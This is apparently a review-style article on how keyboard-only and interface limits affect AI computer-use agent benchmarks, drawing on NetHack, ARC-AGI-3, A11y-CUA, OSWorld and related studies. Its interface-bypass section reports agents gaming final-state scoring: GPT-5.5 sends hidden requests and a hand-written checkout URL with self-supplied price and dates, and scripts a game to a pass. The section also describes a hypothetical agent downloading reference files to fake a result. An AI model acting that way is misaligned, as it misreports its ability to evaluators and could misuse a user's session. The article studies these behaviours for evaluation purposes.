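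Hu and colleagues measured these two costs separately. An agent's cost of thinking is the number of reasoning tokens the model produces, and its cost of operation is the number of key events. They count the keys a person would press on a US keyboard, so `Abc` is four events because the capital needs Shift. This rule avoids the problem in the spreadsheet example, where one action could stand for one keystroke or 11,600.

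People and agents had similar overall success rates but often succeeded on different tasks. They were more alike in how much effort each task took. Tasks that took people many keystrokes also tended to take agents many, and there was a weaker correlation between the time people needed and the tokens models used. The keystroke correlation makes sense because the program's design sets the minimum number of keystrokes for each task. The difference in which tasks they completed is more of a problem for comparing agents with a human baseline, because an agent that matches the human average may still fail tasks that people find easy. With only six people, though, it's hard to say which tasks those are.

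### Three tests with game controls

Games, like terminals, are normally controlled with keys, but few of them offer a shell. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six games, the hardest of which was NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s. People play it in a terminal, with a separate key for each of dozens of commands. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) used commercial games from the 1990s, such as *Doom II* and *Kirby's Dream Land*. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) used puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation wrote for it.

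| | NetHack in BALROG | ARC-AGI-3 | VideoGameBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Names of commands, such as "north", which the harness carries out | Up to five keys and undo, plus a click on a cell in some games | Key or button presses with hold times, plus a mouse in some PC games |
| Observation | A description in words and a map made of text characters, with or without an image | A grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors | The raw game picture |
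| Score | Progress through the game, from 0 to 100 | Levels completed, with a penalty for using more actions than people | Share of the game completed, by checkpoints |
| Human comparison | Years to master, without outside guides | At least two of ten members of the public solved each game | One player completed the first levels of a few games |
| Best result | 1.5% (2024) | 100% (November 2026) | 0.48% (May 2025) |
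| Does the game wait? | Yes | Yes | Only in some games |

Two of the three tests allow some pointer input, so only NetHack is strictly a keyboard test. The three games from Nintendo's Game Boy consoles in VideoGameBench's public test set come closest, since those consoles had only eight buttons.

The NetHack and VideoGameBench results are too old to be evidence about current models. The 1.5% score is from o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from October 2026, still warns students not to expect a high NetHack score from the agents they build, but that advice is for a class exercise. The way the models failed is still interesting. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food in NetHack, although it could explain that rotten food is dangerous when asked. It had the right key available but didn't apply what it knew when choosing an action,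 which Paglieri and colleagues call a gap between knowing and doing.

The 0.48% score on VideoGameBench is an average over ten games. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*, and scored zero on the other nine games.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The instructions in ARC-AGI-3 say only that the model is playing a game and should win. The model has to find out what the keys and the objects on the grid do, and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

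For each level that the agent completes, the score is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* the number that a fairly typical successful person took on a first attempt. A cap slightly above 1 stops a single lucky shortcut from distorting the average. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level. The official tests end a level after about five times the human count, so a level that the agent completes just in time is worth around 4%.

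Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that completes only the first level scores at most about 7%. When the benchmark came out in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.5%. An agent would get about the same score if it completed the first level as efficiently as a person in one game out of thirteen and no levels in the others.

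The paper's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each game, not that the average person would finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The number *h* is also based only on people who completed the level. An agent that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical participant, who failed some games altogether.

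### What a small set of keys isolates

The ARC Prize Foundation kept the controls simple so that the difficulty would come from the rules of the game. A model with five keys can't fail by misjudging a pixel position or not knowing a command. It also has no shell, so it can't search the web, read the game's source code or write a program that plays for it. Its failures then come mainly from misreading the grid, exploring badly, forgetting what it has learned or planning poorly.

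A game with only five keys can still be mostly a test of memory, because scores can depend heavily on what the harness preserves between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the same private games with the same controls. In the standard harness, the model carries only its own written notes from one turn to the next. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long histories. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

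OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. The company got 38.3% with the same two features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That would be nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI's own report is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so the two scores may come from different sets of games. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted the settings as fair because every customer could use them and OpenAI hadn't developed them for this test. He still ruled out harnesses with built-in knowledge of the benchmark.

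In early testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had designed the harness around three public games, and it helped only where its strategies fit.

A code tool changes the test more than extra memory does. ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves an agent makes in the game, so an agent that can run Python could build a copy of the game, try thousands of moves there and play only the winning sequence. GPT-6 Astra did something close to this in a harness called PRO-LONG. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The people in the human baseline had no code tool. ARC Prize allows the approach in its separate competition, where a small open model that writes and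 runs Python won the first milestone prize.

A small key set also makes it possible to succeed by searching. With five keys, each position leads to at most five others, and many sequences lead back to the same place. Allowing a click on the grid adds 4,096 possible actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that systematically maps a game's positions without any training. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games, far more than the language models of the time. The finished benchmark makes this harder. Except for the easy first levels, the foundation rejected any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts, and the squared score gives little credit for blind exploration.

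With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average, which doesn't look like blind search. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its perfect score. Smaller models still score close to what the best models did in spring. Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 2.8%.

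### When the game doesn't wait

NetHack and ARC-AGI-3 do not change until the agent acts, so the state *s* that produced the observation is still current when the action *a* arrives. In a real-time game, the state changes while the model is thinking. A Game Boy draws about 60 frames a second, so if a model takes three seconds to reply, its button press arrives about 180 frames late. By then, an approaching enemy may have already hit the player. Zhang and colleagues saw this regularly in VideoGameBench, and found that it got worse when they gave the model more earlier frames and notes, because longer inputs take longer to process.

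A model can compensate for acting on old information by planning ahead. VideoGameBench accepts sequences of presses and timed holds, such as holding Up for two seconds, so one reply can cover a longer stretch of play. But the model must then choose later moves by guessing the effects of earlier ones.

To separate slow replies from poor decisions, Zhang and colleagues also made VideoGameBench Lite, in which the game pauses until the model replies. The best score there was 1.6%, compared with 0.48% in the full test. Only three of the six Lite games are in the main test set, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of slow replies. Scores on individual games are better evidence. Three of the seven public games in the main test, including *Civilization* and *Pokémon Crystal*, don't require quick reactions, and the best result on any of them was 0.9%. So slow replies handicapped the models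 of early 2025 but can't have been their main problem.

The decisions have improved a lot since then. OpenAI mentions in its July report that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. *Pokémon* games let the player take as long as necessary over each turn, so this result shows little about whether current models can keep up with *Doom II*.

Terminals fall between these cases. A shell prompt waits indefinitely, but a program that is already running continues while the model generates its next action, and a log may scroll past before the harness reads the screen. With eight hours for each task, a delay of a few seconds rarely matters, and the same is true of most office software. A high score on a turn-based test is no evidence that an agent can handle real-time control.

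### Familiar commands and unfamiliar rules

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus 2. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 66.1% on the first test and 0.18% on the second. Both tests have simple controls, so the difference has to come from what the agent does with them. Part of it comes from ARC-AGI-3's squared score and, judging by the later results with the adapter, from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning. But models have also been trained on decades of manuals, tutorials and error messages for terminals, while the private ARC-AGI-3 games have no manuals to train on.

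The comparison looks different for the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 64.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench's developers keep replacing easy tasks with harder ones, and some current tasks would take a specialist many hours, so the gap doesn't mean that the model is now better at learning new rules than at using known commands.

Terminal tasks can also involve learning. One of the original Terminal-Bench tasks has a custom encryption program that the model can't have seen before, and the agent learns to use it by reading the built-in help. Language models are very good at learning this way. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to learn by pressing keys and watching what happens. The new terminal programs that Hu and colleagues tested require some of both, because the screen shows labels and hints but the agent still has to try things out.

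A test also becomes less unfamiliar once it is public. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model's score of 30.2% in July was almost four times the previous record. The private games differ from the public ones, so the model can't simply have memorized the answers, but it may have practiced on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check on this with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller there. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

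## Graphical software without a mouse

Unlike terminals, most graphical programs expect the user to point at things, so a keyboard-only rule should cost an agent more there. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, measured the cost directly. They gave the same 60 tasks to people and to agents, some working with a mouse and some without, and presented the results in April at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. ("A11y" is a common abbreviation of "accessibility", and CUA stands for computer-use agent.)

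### How the experiment worked

The tasks are everyday jobs on Windows, twelve in each of five categories: web browsing, system operations, document editing, media, and "workflow", which mostly means moving material between programs. One system task is to lower the screen brightness to 50%, and one workflow task is to copy talking points from a Word document into the notes of a PowerPoint presentation. Fifteen of the tasks are OSWorld tasks adapted for Windows. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues checked that every task could be done with either a keyboard or a mouse.

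Eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people each attempted all 60 tasks. The second group, called the blind participants below, used only a keyboard and a screen reader, a program that speaks the name of the item in focus. They had used computers for about 19 years on average and screen readers for 14. An attempt ended when the participant reached the required result or after roughly eight minutes. Participants could look up instructions in a search engine.

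The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, under three conditions:

- In the default condition, the agent had a mouse and keyboard and a limit of 50 steps.
- In the keyboard-only condition, it could send only keystrokes and had 100 steps. NVDA, a free screen reader, was running on the machine.
- In the magnified condition, it had a mouse and keyboard and 100 steps, but it saw only part of the desktop, enlarged to 150%.

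The agents worked from screenshots in all three. The researchers then watched the recordings and judged by hand whether each run had succeeded.

### Scores with and without the mouse

| | Success | Seconds per task | Mouse actions | Keyboard actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted participants | 99.1% | 92 | 52 | 21 |
| Blind participants | 84.6% | 211 | 0 | 179 |
| Sonnet 4.5, default | 78.3% | 325 | 38 | 67 |
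| Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 41.7% | 651 | 0 | 211 |
| Sonnet 4.5, magnified | 28.3% | 1,072 | 65 | 242 |
| Qwen3-VL, default | 20.0% | 135 | 83 | 55 |
| Qwen3-VL, keyboard only | 0% | 585 | 0 | 17 |
| Qwen3-VL, magnified | 0% | 257 | 68 | 4 |

The last two columns are averages per task. Each typed character counts separately, and pressing and releasing a mouse button counts as two actions.

Without the mouse, Sonnet 4.5 completed 25 tasks, down from 47, and took twice as long. Qwen3-VL completed none, down from 12. The sighted participants failed only four of their 480 attempts. In one of those, a participant knew that PowerPoint could turn a slide upright but couldn't find the setting, which is three levels down in the Design menu.

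The drop varied a lot between categories. The next table shows how many of 12 tasks Sonnet 4.5 completed, alongside the blind participants' success rate.

| Category | Blind participants | Default agent | Keyboard-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System operations | 93.8% | 12 | 9 |
| Web browsing | 92.7% | 10 | 6 |
| Document editing | 87.5% | 8 | 7 |
| Workflow | 65.6% | 7 | 2 |
| Media | 83.3% | 10 | 1 |

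Document editing hardly suffered. Microsoft Office has keyboard access to almost every command, and models can learn its shortcuts from the many guides written about them. Media tasks fell from ten completed to one, accounting for nine of the 22 tasks lost, probably because video players and photo editors rely on sliders and on controls that appear only when the pointer is over the picture. But blind participants completed 83% of the media tasks on the same software, so most of them can be done from the keyboard. With twelve tasks per category, a difference of one or two means little, but the drop in media tasks is too large to put down to luck.

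Some of the study's figures contradict each other. The figures above come from its table of per-task averages wherever that table has an entry. The blind participants' success rate appears elsewhere in the study as 85% and as 86.9%. The default agent has two scores for media tasks and two for workflow tasks, and only one combination adds up to its total of 47 tasks. The blind participants' success rate in document editing is 87.5% in one place and 58.3% in another, and only the higher figure fits their overall rate. The most serious conflict is over the magnified agent, which completed 17 tasks according to the table but only two according to the text. Both numbers are below the 25 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 completed by keyboard, so restricting what the agent could see reduced its success more than taking away its mouse.

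### How a keyboard run goes wrong

One workflow task includes saving an Excel spreadsheet as a CSV file, a plain-text table format. Every run began with all programs closed. The table gives a handwritten example of a keyboard route and lists what happens at each step if the agent is wrong about where the focus is.

| Step | Keys | If the focus is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Open the folder | Win+E, then Ctrl+L, the folder's path and Enter | The path goes into another window |
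| Open the spreadsheet | The first letters of its name, then Enter | The letters go into the address bar |
| Open the Save As dialog | F12 | Nothing happens, because Excel isn't in front |
| Choose the CSV format | Tab to the list of file types, then C | The letter C replaces the file name |
| Save | Enter | Enter may press Cancel |

With keyboard control, one unnoticed slip can misdirect everything that follows, whereas a misplaced click doesn't change where the next one lands. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues saw this happen after dialogs and pop-up panels, when the keyboard-only agent lost track of which window was active and kept sending commands to the wrong program. The blind participants regularly confirmed which window or pane they were in before acting.

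Without a pointer, the agent had to press Tab or an arrow key repeatedly to reach a button that the default agent could click, and each extra keystroke was another chance to slip. A hypothetical agent that misjudges the focus once in every hundred keystrokes and never recovers would complete a 10-key route about 90% of the time and a 100-key route about 37% of the time. Recovering from errors therefore matters much more with a keyboard than with a mouse.

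The agent was bad at recovering from mistakes. When blind participants selected the wrong item, they usually selected the right one or repeated the last step, then continued from there. The agent often replayed a long sequence or restarted the whole task. In the example above, an agent that has typed C into the file name can fix it with a few keys. If it goes back to File Explorer instead, it has to repeat the entire route and could make another mistake at any step.

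The agent also stopped early. Finding the right document took so much effort that the agent often treated this as the goal and ended the run without editing anything. In other runs it did everything except the last keystroke, for example setting up an export to PDF but never pressing Save. The agents with a mouse also left out final confirmations, so this failure comes from not checking the result rather than from using the keyboard.

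Qwen3-VL rarely got far enough to make such mistakes. It kept pressing Alt+Tab, which switches between open windows, to look for a program that was not open. On average, it used fewer than one application per task, although most tasks needed at least two, and typed about one character. Pressing the Windows key and typing the program's name would have got it past this point.

### How experienced keyboard users work

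Blind participants used the keyboard mostly to navigate. Tab and the arrow keys made up 72% of their keyboard actions, but only 37% of the keyboard-only agent's. The agent typed more than three times as many characters, partly because it entered long file paths and commands where participants explored a folder or menu. In some runs, Sonnet 4.5 did the task from the Windows command prompt, so the keyboard-only condition didn't prevent the use of a shell. The agent still failed 35 of the 60 tasks.

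Participants moved around in three main ways. Some stepped through the controls one at a time and listened to each name. Some jumped with shortcuts such as Ctrl+L to reach the browser's address bar or Ctrl+F to search a page. Others worked through menus, using Alt to open Office's ribbon and the Windows key to start programs. Most people mixed these methods, and the choice strongly affected the length of a task. To make a bar chart in Excel, one participant who mostly stepped through the controls needed 598 actions and nearly 12 minutes. Another, who relied on menu and selection shortcuts, needed 245 actions and about 8 minutes.

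Fewer keystrokes didn't always save time. On one web task, a participant who jumped used 64 actions and took 237 seconds, while one who stepped used 77 actions and took 77 seconds. The first participant spent longer confirming each move.

Everyone in the group routinely checked that their actions had worked. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking, sometimes repeated an action, and listened for messages such as "Saved" or "Submitted" before they moved on. When one route failed, they tried another. For example, if they couldn't reach the browser's bookmark button, they opened the context menu with Shift+F10 or looked for a different shortcut.

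A second analysis traces the extra keystrokes to navigation. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) labeled every action in the recordings of 30 of the tasks by its purpose. Blind participants needed 9.72 actions each time they navigated to something, compared with 1.30 for sighted participants. The two groups needed nearly the same number of actions for selecting and typing, so a keyboard is about as good as a mouse for working on a target once the user has reached it.

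Knowing one shortcut can eliminate many of those extra actions. Three screen-reader users in the same recordings converted a spreadsheet to another format. One pressed F12 to open the Save As dialog and finished in 42 actions. The second went through the File menu with Alt+F and A and took 70. The third moved through the menu item by item and took 100. All three finished the task using only the keyboard, but two of them would have failed under a limit of 50 actions.

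The keyboard-only agent used 102 distinct keys and shortcuts in these tasks, while the eight blind participants used 225 between them. This comparison is unfair to the agent because it sets one model against a group. A better sign of the difference is that the agent made fewer corrections than the participants did and seldom looked for help, whereas some participants searched online for instructions or asked a screen-reader assistant when they got stuck.

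The keyboard-only agent usually understood what it was supposed to do. In about 77% of its runs, the last goal it worked on was the one people most often finished with on the same task, compared with about 97% for the default agent. That 77% is well above the keyboard-only agent's 41.7% success rate on the full set of tasks, which is consistent with it often pursuing the right goal but failing to achieve it.

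### The task that all eight blind participants failed

All the sighted participants completed one workflow task that none of the blind participants did. The task was to record an area of the screen with Windows' Snipping Tool while doing a sum on the calculator, and then put the video into a presentation. The sighted participants selected the area by dragging a rectangle around it.

Dragging out a rectangle depends only on where the drag starts and ends, so W3C's rule requires an accessible program to offer a way to do it with keys. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues report that such a way existed, but it used complicated shortcuts that the participants didn't know. The task was probably also hard because choosing part of a screen is a visual job. A screen reader gives little help in judging whether a rectangle covers the calculator, which an agent with screenshots could at least see.

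These participants had almost two decades of experience with computers, and they completed most of the other tasks. Their failure shows that the shortcuts were obscure and the task was poorly suited to speech, not that they were bad at planning or solving problems. The same would be true of a keyboard-only agent that failed this task.

The recording task also lowers the human baseline for its category. Blind participants succeeded in 63 of 96 workflow attempts, or 65.6%. Without it, the figure would be 63 of 88, or 71.6%. The baseline may also be slightly low because participants controlled the researchers' laptop over a remote connection, and two of them first tried personal shortcuts that weren't set up on it.

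### How much of the drop comes from the missing mouse

The drop from 78.3% to 41.7% is too large to be sampling error. If the 60 tasks are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 20 to 53 percentage points. The cause is harder to determine, because the keyboard-only condition differed from the default one in other ways besides the lack of a mouse.

The screen reader was one difference. The agent could see its effects on the screen but couldn't hear the spoken feedback that blind participants relied on, and it had no accessibility tree either. The screen reader could also change what the keys did. In their second analysis, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give the example of Shift+H, which types a capital H in a text field but moves to a heading when a screen reader is active. An agent that didn't allow for this could move to another part of a web page by pressing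 an ordinary letter.

The prompts also differed. The default agent was told to outline a short plan and take a screenshot after each action. The keyboard-only agent was told that it was working for a blind user, must never use the mouse or scroll wheel, and should take a screenshot before and after each action. These instructions seem harmless, and some should have helped.

The keyboard-only agent had a limit of 100 steps instead of 50, but this advantage may have been smaller than it looks because taking a screenshot is an action in Anthropic's tool. If the harness counted each screenshot as a step, an agent that followed the prompts literally could take 25 other actions in the default condition and about 33 in the keyboard-only one. Blind participants needed about two and a half times as many actions as sighted ones, so an agent allowed only a third more might run out of steps.

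To separate these causes, someone would need to run the same model with and without the mouse, using the same prompt, the same generous limit and no screen reader. Until then, the 37-point drop is best read as the combined effect of losing the mouse and working in an awkward setup. I expect losing the mouse accounts for most of it, since the failures the researchers describe largely involve reaching controls and keeping track of the focus.

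The comparison with people is also incomplete because the study had no sighted participants working without a mouse. The blind participants had years of practice with keys, while the default agent used no key combinations in its 60 runs. Most sighted people would presumably also do worse if they suddenly lost their mouse, though perhaps by less than 37 points.

### Software that loses the focus

Sometimes the program is at fault. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker that presses keys at random on a website and tests the page's responses against rules about sequences of events. One rule is that when a dialog opens, the focus must move inside it. The checker reported 309 faults on 31 websites, and the researchers confirmed 274 of them.

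On one site, pressing Enter on a button lowered a quantity from two to one, and the page then lost keyboard focus. On another, pressing Space on "Add to List" opened a dialog but left the focus on the button behind it. If an agent then types, its keystrokes go to the button, even though the screenshot shows the dialog in front. These sites were AI-generated copies of real ones, so the number of faults may not be typical of the web. Such faults can explain only part of the agent's failures in the A11y-CUA study, because blind participants succeeded with the same software far more often.

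Ge and colleagues compared their checker with an agent that worked through tasks using the keyboard and a screen reader's output. The agent hit its step limit in 59.3% of 516 runs and made at least one recorded action error in 71.1%. Models could also misinterpret the screen reader's output. In one run, pressing the Down key changed a selected clothing size from "All sizes" to "XS", but the model reviewing the run concluded that nothing had changed because the screen reader had already mentioned "XS" in the list of options. The whole comparison cost about $63 for a billion tokens at DeepSeek V4 Flash's prices, so it is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

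### Newer models and better shortcuts

No one seems to have published a rerun of the keyboard-only condition on a 2026 model, and the second analysis of A11y-CUA reuses the original runs. Agents have improved a great deal on OSWorld-Verified since Sonnet 4.5, so the 41.7% figure is a poor estimate of what current agents can do without a mouse. Better planning and checking should help with any controls, but a higher score with a mouse doesn't show how well a model knows keyboard shortcuts.

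Some of the same weaknesses appear when agents don't have to use the keyboard. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people gave an agent instructions during three weeks of ordinary computer use. The agent received screenshots and a list of the controls on the screen, and acted on those controls through Windows' automation service. GPT-5 completed 52.5% of 1,258 commands. About a fifth of its unsuccessful attempts involved controls hidden behind other menus or dialogs. It could set a Word document's margins to "Narrow", a visible menu option, but failed to set custom margins, which require opening a dialog. A keyboard-only agent has this problem and also has to move the focus.

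One remedy is to give agents the information that screen readers already use. *Tactile* (2026) describes a system that passes on each control's role, name, value and state, and reads the image of the screen when a program doesn't supply them. With this information, a keyboard-only agent could identify the element it is about to act on without having to find a thin outline in a screenshot.

Another approach is to tell the agent which shortcuts to use. When Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gave the keyboard-only agent a list of relevant key combinations for each task, its success rate improved by 16.66%, with a lot of variation. That could mean ten more tasks if the figure is in percentage points, or about four if it is relative to the original score. Even the larger gain would leave the agent 12 tasks short of its score with a mouse, so not knowing the shortcuts was only part of the problem.

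Experiments on phones had similar results. *MAS-Bench* (2025) gave agents 88 ready-made shortcuts that skip parts of an app's interface. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on tasks involving several apps rose from 0% to 23.4%. General-purpose models adapted better than models specialized in operating interfaces, which didn't automatically benefit because they had trouble choosing the right shortcut. These shortcuts aren't key combinations, but agents have to decide when to use either.

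Recent training work has focused more on bypassing the graphical interface than on navigating it by keyboard. *HybridCUA* (2026) notes that agents still work mainly by clicking, typing and scrolling, even where a short program would do the job, and trains a model to combine the graphical interface with the command line. This is a sensible approach for converting a spreadsheet, but it would not teach an agent to track keyboard focus in a program that it can operate only through windows and menus.

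## What "only" rules out: scripts, shells and other ways around the interface

In some A11y-CUA runs, Sonnet 4.5 worked from the Windows command prompt. These runs met the keyboard-only condition, but they show little about whether the model can navigate a graphical program without a mouse. They are examples of interface bypass, in which an agent gets the required result through a script, a shell command or a direct request to a server instead of the interface the test's designers intended.

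### An allowed route, an unforeseen one and a faked result

Sometimes the designers accept either the graphical interface or the terminal. One OSWorld task asks the agent to install a VS Code extension from a file. A person would probably use the menus, but typing `code --install-extension /home/user/test.vsix` in a terminal does the same thing, and the instruction doesn't specify which to use.

Sometimes an agent does what the user asked by a route the designers didn't foresee. If it can't get a website's booking button to work, for example, it might look up the request that the button sends to the server and send it directly.

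An agent can also change whatever the scoring program inspects without doing the task. OSWorld's tasks and reference files are public, so an agent could in principle download the finished spreadsheet and save it in the right folder. Epoch AI raises this possibility in an audit of the benchmark but knows of no model that has done it. Such a run wouldn't show that the agent can do the task for a user, because the method requires a finished copy of the user's spreadsheet to exist already.

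A final-state check gives all three the same score. In *OS-Omni*, Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark that spans desktops, phones and the web, write their scoring rule as

*R*(*τ*) = *g*(*s*<sub>T</sub>)

where *τ* is the whole run, *s*<sub>T</sub> is the state of the machine at the end and *g* is the scoring program. The agent's steps don't appear on the right-hand side.

### How much of OSWorld needs a graphical interface

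In Epoch AI's audit, one researcher classified every OSWorld task and a second checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some specify it, such as a task to force a frozen LibreOffice Writer to quit from the command line. The designers intended the agent to use a graphical program for another 30% or so, but it can do much of that work with terminal commands and Python scripts instead. Many of these are spreadsheet tasks. One, similar to the earlier worked example, is to fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. For that task, the agent needs the screen for little more than finding out which file is open. Together, the two groups make up roughly 160 of the 361 tasks.

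Agents take these routes even when their harness has no tool for running code. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install openpyxl and pandas, two Python libraries for handling tables, to collect contact details from a set of documents. The leaderboard category for models that don't use code, which Claude Fable 5 leads with 86.0%, may therefore include runs in which a model opened a terminal and typed commands. That score is not a reliable measure of the share of tasks the model can do with windows and menus.

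The 45% is also probably too low. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report running OSWorld with an agent that had a command line and received no images. It solved most of the tasks, about as many as an agent using the same model with screenshots, in half as many steps. Linux programs usually keep their settings in files, which may be why a command can often change an option that a person would look for in a dialog.

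Some developers give their agents a shell on purpose. The action space in Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) includes `cli_command`, which runs a shell command, alongside the usual clicks, drags and typing. The team reasons that a graphical interface gives access to nearly any program, while commands are better for processing data and handling files. On computer tasks, commands and clicks became the model's two most common types of action. The model scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, almost the same as Holo3's 80.4% in the category without code, but the similar scores don't mean the two models are equally good with a mouse and keyboard.

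The share of commands in a run is a poor measure of how often an agent bypasses the graphical interface, because commands can also use that interface. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 had a screenshot tool but took screenshots by shell command 2.2 times as often as with the tool. It also controlled the mouse, keyboard and windows through commands another 521 times. The share of its actions that involved the graphical interface was 33.9% when classified by the tool it called, but 62.9% when classified by what each command did.

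### A hotel booking and a dinosaur game

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper on OSWorld's successor, documents agents bypassing the graphical interface in much longer tasks. They worked from screenshots, and the harness didn't stop them from opening a terminal. Terminal commands made up about a quarter of their actions, nearly as large a share as clicks.

In one task, the user wants the agent to select the Deluxe Suite at a Paris hotel on a copy of a travel website and to leave the personal details blank. A promotional pop-up covers part of the page and keeps moving, so by the time the agent's click arrives, the close button is somewhere else. GPT-5.5 had repeated trouble with the pop-up and with buttons that didn't respond, and then went around the page:

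| Step | What GPT-5.5 did |
|---|---|
| 53 | Typed code into the browser's address bar to fetch the site's program files and search them for the hotel's name |
| 102 | Found the hidden requests that the site uses for this task, including one that opens the hotel's page |
| 135 | Sent the request that opens the checkout for the Deluxe Suite, using the browser's logged-in session |
| 138 | Reached the checkout page through an address it had written itself, and stopped |

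The agent earned full marks. The page showed the right hotel and room, but the agent had put the dates, number of guests and price into the URL by hand. On a real site, the hotel might not offer the price that a customer supplies.

A keyboard-only condition wouldn't have prevented any of this, because an address bar accepts typed code. The keyboard might even have solved the original problem. If the pop-up can receive keyboard focus, an agent can close it with Tab and Enter wherever it is on the screen.

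Another task is the dinosaur game built into Chrome, in which the player has to jump over obstacles in time. GPT-5.5 added a script to the page, and the script played the game to a passing score by reading the picture and pressing the keys. XLANG Lab's researchers labeled the run "untested" for the skill they wanted to examine, which was acting on a screen that changes between the screenshot and the action.

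Six of the 108 tasks involve reacting in time. GPT-5.5 fully completed three of them, more than any other model in the comparison, but two of the three appear to be the hotel and dinosaur tasks. Its 50% score is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can react in time, though it does show that the model is good at finding ways to avoid having to.

The researchers found that agents read hidden application data in about 14% of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and they classed about 33% of the runs as "bypassing user-visible interfaces". The second category is broader than interface bypass as defined here, because it also includes changing system settings, which occurred in 35 of Opus 4.7's runs, and forcing programs to quit. Changing a program's internal data, making hidden requests and reusing a login session are closer to the definition used here. Together they account for at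 most 28 runs, or 13%, and the true number may be lower because one run can count under several headings.

None of this includes ordinary scripting. In a separate classification, GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code or direct file editing in 77 of 108 tasks, while Opus 4.7 did so in only 15. (A chart in the same paper gives 78% and 37%, apparently counted differently.) The same benchmark can therefore measure mostly programming in one model and mostly screen use in another, even when both have the same tools.

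### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the interface matters by giving agents the same 440 tasks through different interfaces. The tasks covered 18 desktop programs, including GIMP, Chrome, LibreOffice and the sound editor Audacity. One group of agents worked through the graphical user interface (GUI), using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The other worked through a command-line interface (CLI) using CLI-Anything, a project that packages the functions of desktop programs as commands.

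If screen agents score 60% on one benchmark and command-line agents score 50% on another, the gap could come from harder tasks, a less convenient starting point or a stricter scoring program. Zhou and colleagues ruled out these explanations by giving both groups the same goals, starting states and final-state checks. They also dropped tasks that made sense in only one interface and rewrote the instructions to describe only the result, since an instruction such as "open the Tracks menu" helps only screen agents.

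| Model | By screen | By command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The best screen agent beat the best command-line agent by 59.1% to 48.2%, but the screen agent used GPT-5.4 and the command-line agent used the newer GPT-5.5. The three models tested with both interfaces scored at least about twice as high on the screen as on the command line. The agents still weren't fully matched, because the command-line runs used Codex and Claude Code as harnesses. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes a stricter design that keeps the agent fixed as well as the model and changes only the interface.

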